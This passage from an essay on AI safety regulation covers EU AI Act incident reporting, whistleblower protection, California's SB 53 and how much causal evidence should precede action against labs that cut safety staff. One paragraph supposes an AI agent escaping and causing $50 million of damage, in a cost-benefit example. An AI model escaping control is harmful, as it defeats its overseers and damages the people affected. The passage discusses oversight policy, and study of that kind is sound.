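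The code also sets stricter requirements for incidents. A signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must send a final report with the chain of events and a root-cause analysis that covers any failed safeguards. However, the company writes this analysis itself and nothing requires it to consider staffing, so a lab could describe the missed alert accurately without mentioning that it had halved the team.

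CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. The Act behind it is binding, however, and the AI Office has had formal powers to investigate and enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the Office prefers to begin with technical discussions with companies, so formal findings may take a while.

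European whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since the same date. According to Koivula and Koch, it extends to contractors, former workers and sometimes people who go public. Insiders can write to the AI Office anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. But AIWI says only people whose contracts fall under EU law are protected against retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco could send the Office her evidence and still have no European protection if her employer punished her.

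### Does action need causal proof?

Some wrongs don't depend on harm. If a lab promises a safety team a fifth of its computing power and supplies a twentieth, it has broken its promise even if nobody gets hurt. Similarly, SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the attorney general can seek a penalty without showing that anyone was injured.

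Watchdogs have already used this approach. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said in September that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Anyone can check whether OpenAI published the assessments. Deciding whether it broke the law would require a closer look at its commitments, but nobody would need to reconstruct an accident.

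Prevention is another reason to act before anyone has proved a cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an agent will escape next year and do $50 million of damage, and a full team would stop 40% of such escapes. Restoring the six jobs would then prevent $6 million of expected damage. If the jobs cost $3 million, the lab should restore them. Yet with the same 40%, the victim of a past escape would probably lose in court, like the customers of the invented factory. (These figures are invented too.)

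Waiting can also cause harm that is hard to foresee. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to gather better evidence in the meantime.

The case against acting early is strongest for rules about headcount. If a law required one safety employee for every ten researchers, a lab could comply by giving its product testers new job titles. It could also hire people with no power to delay a release, much like the safety representatives who attended the meetings about the space shuttle Columbia's wing and agreed with everyone else. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and that mandatory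 transparency is a better starting point. That seems right for staffing ratios, since AI agents may soon do much of the work of the employees these ratios count.

Transparency rules can also discourage labs from making promises and keeping records. A lab can reduce its risk of breaking promises by making fewer of them. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 basically calls for a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. OpenAI's critics could accuse it of missing its 20% target only because it had published one, and other labs may have learned to be more cautious about publishing targets. A review showing that managers knew about a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence, so a cautious lawyer might advise them to write less down.

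The amount of causal evidence needed should therefore depend on the action. Punishing a false statement requires none. A 15% chance that a staff cut contributed to an accident easily justifies asking for the alert logs, and probably justifies restoring six jobs while someone reads them. It is far too low to justify making the lab pay for the lost files. A permanent rule should have better evidence than one accident can provide, and it should regulate the work itself where possible. For example, a regulator could require labs to read urgent alerts within ten minutes and let them work out how many people that takes.
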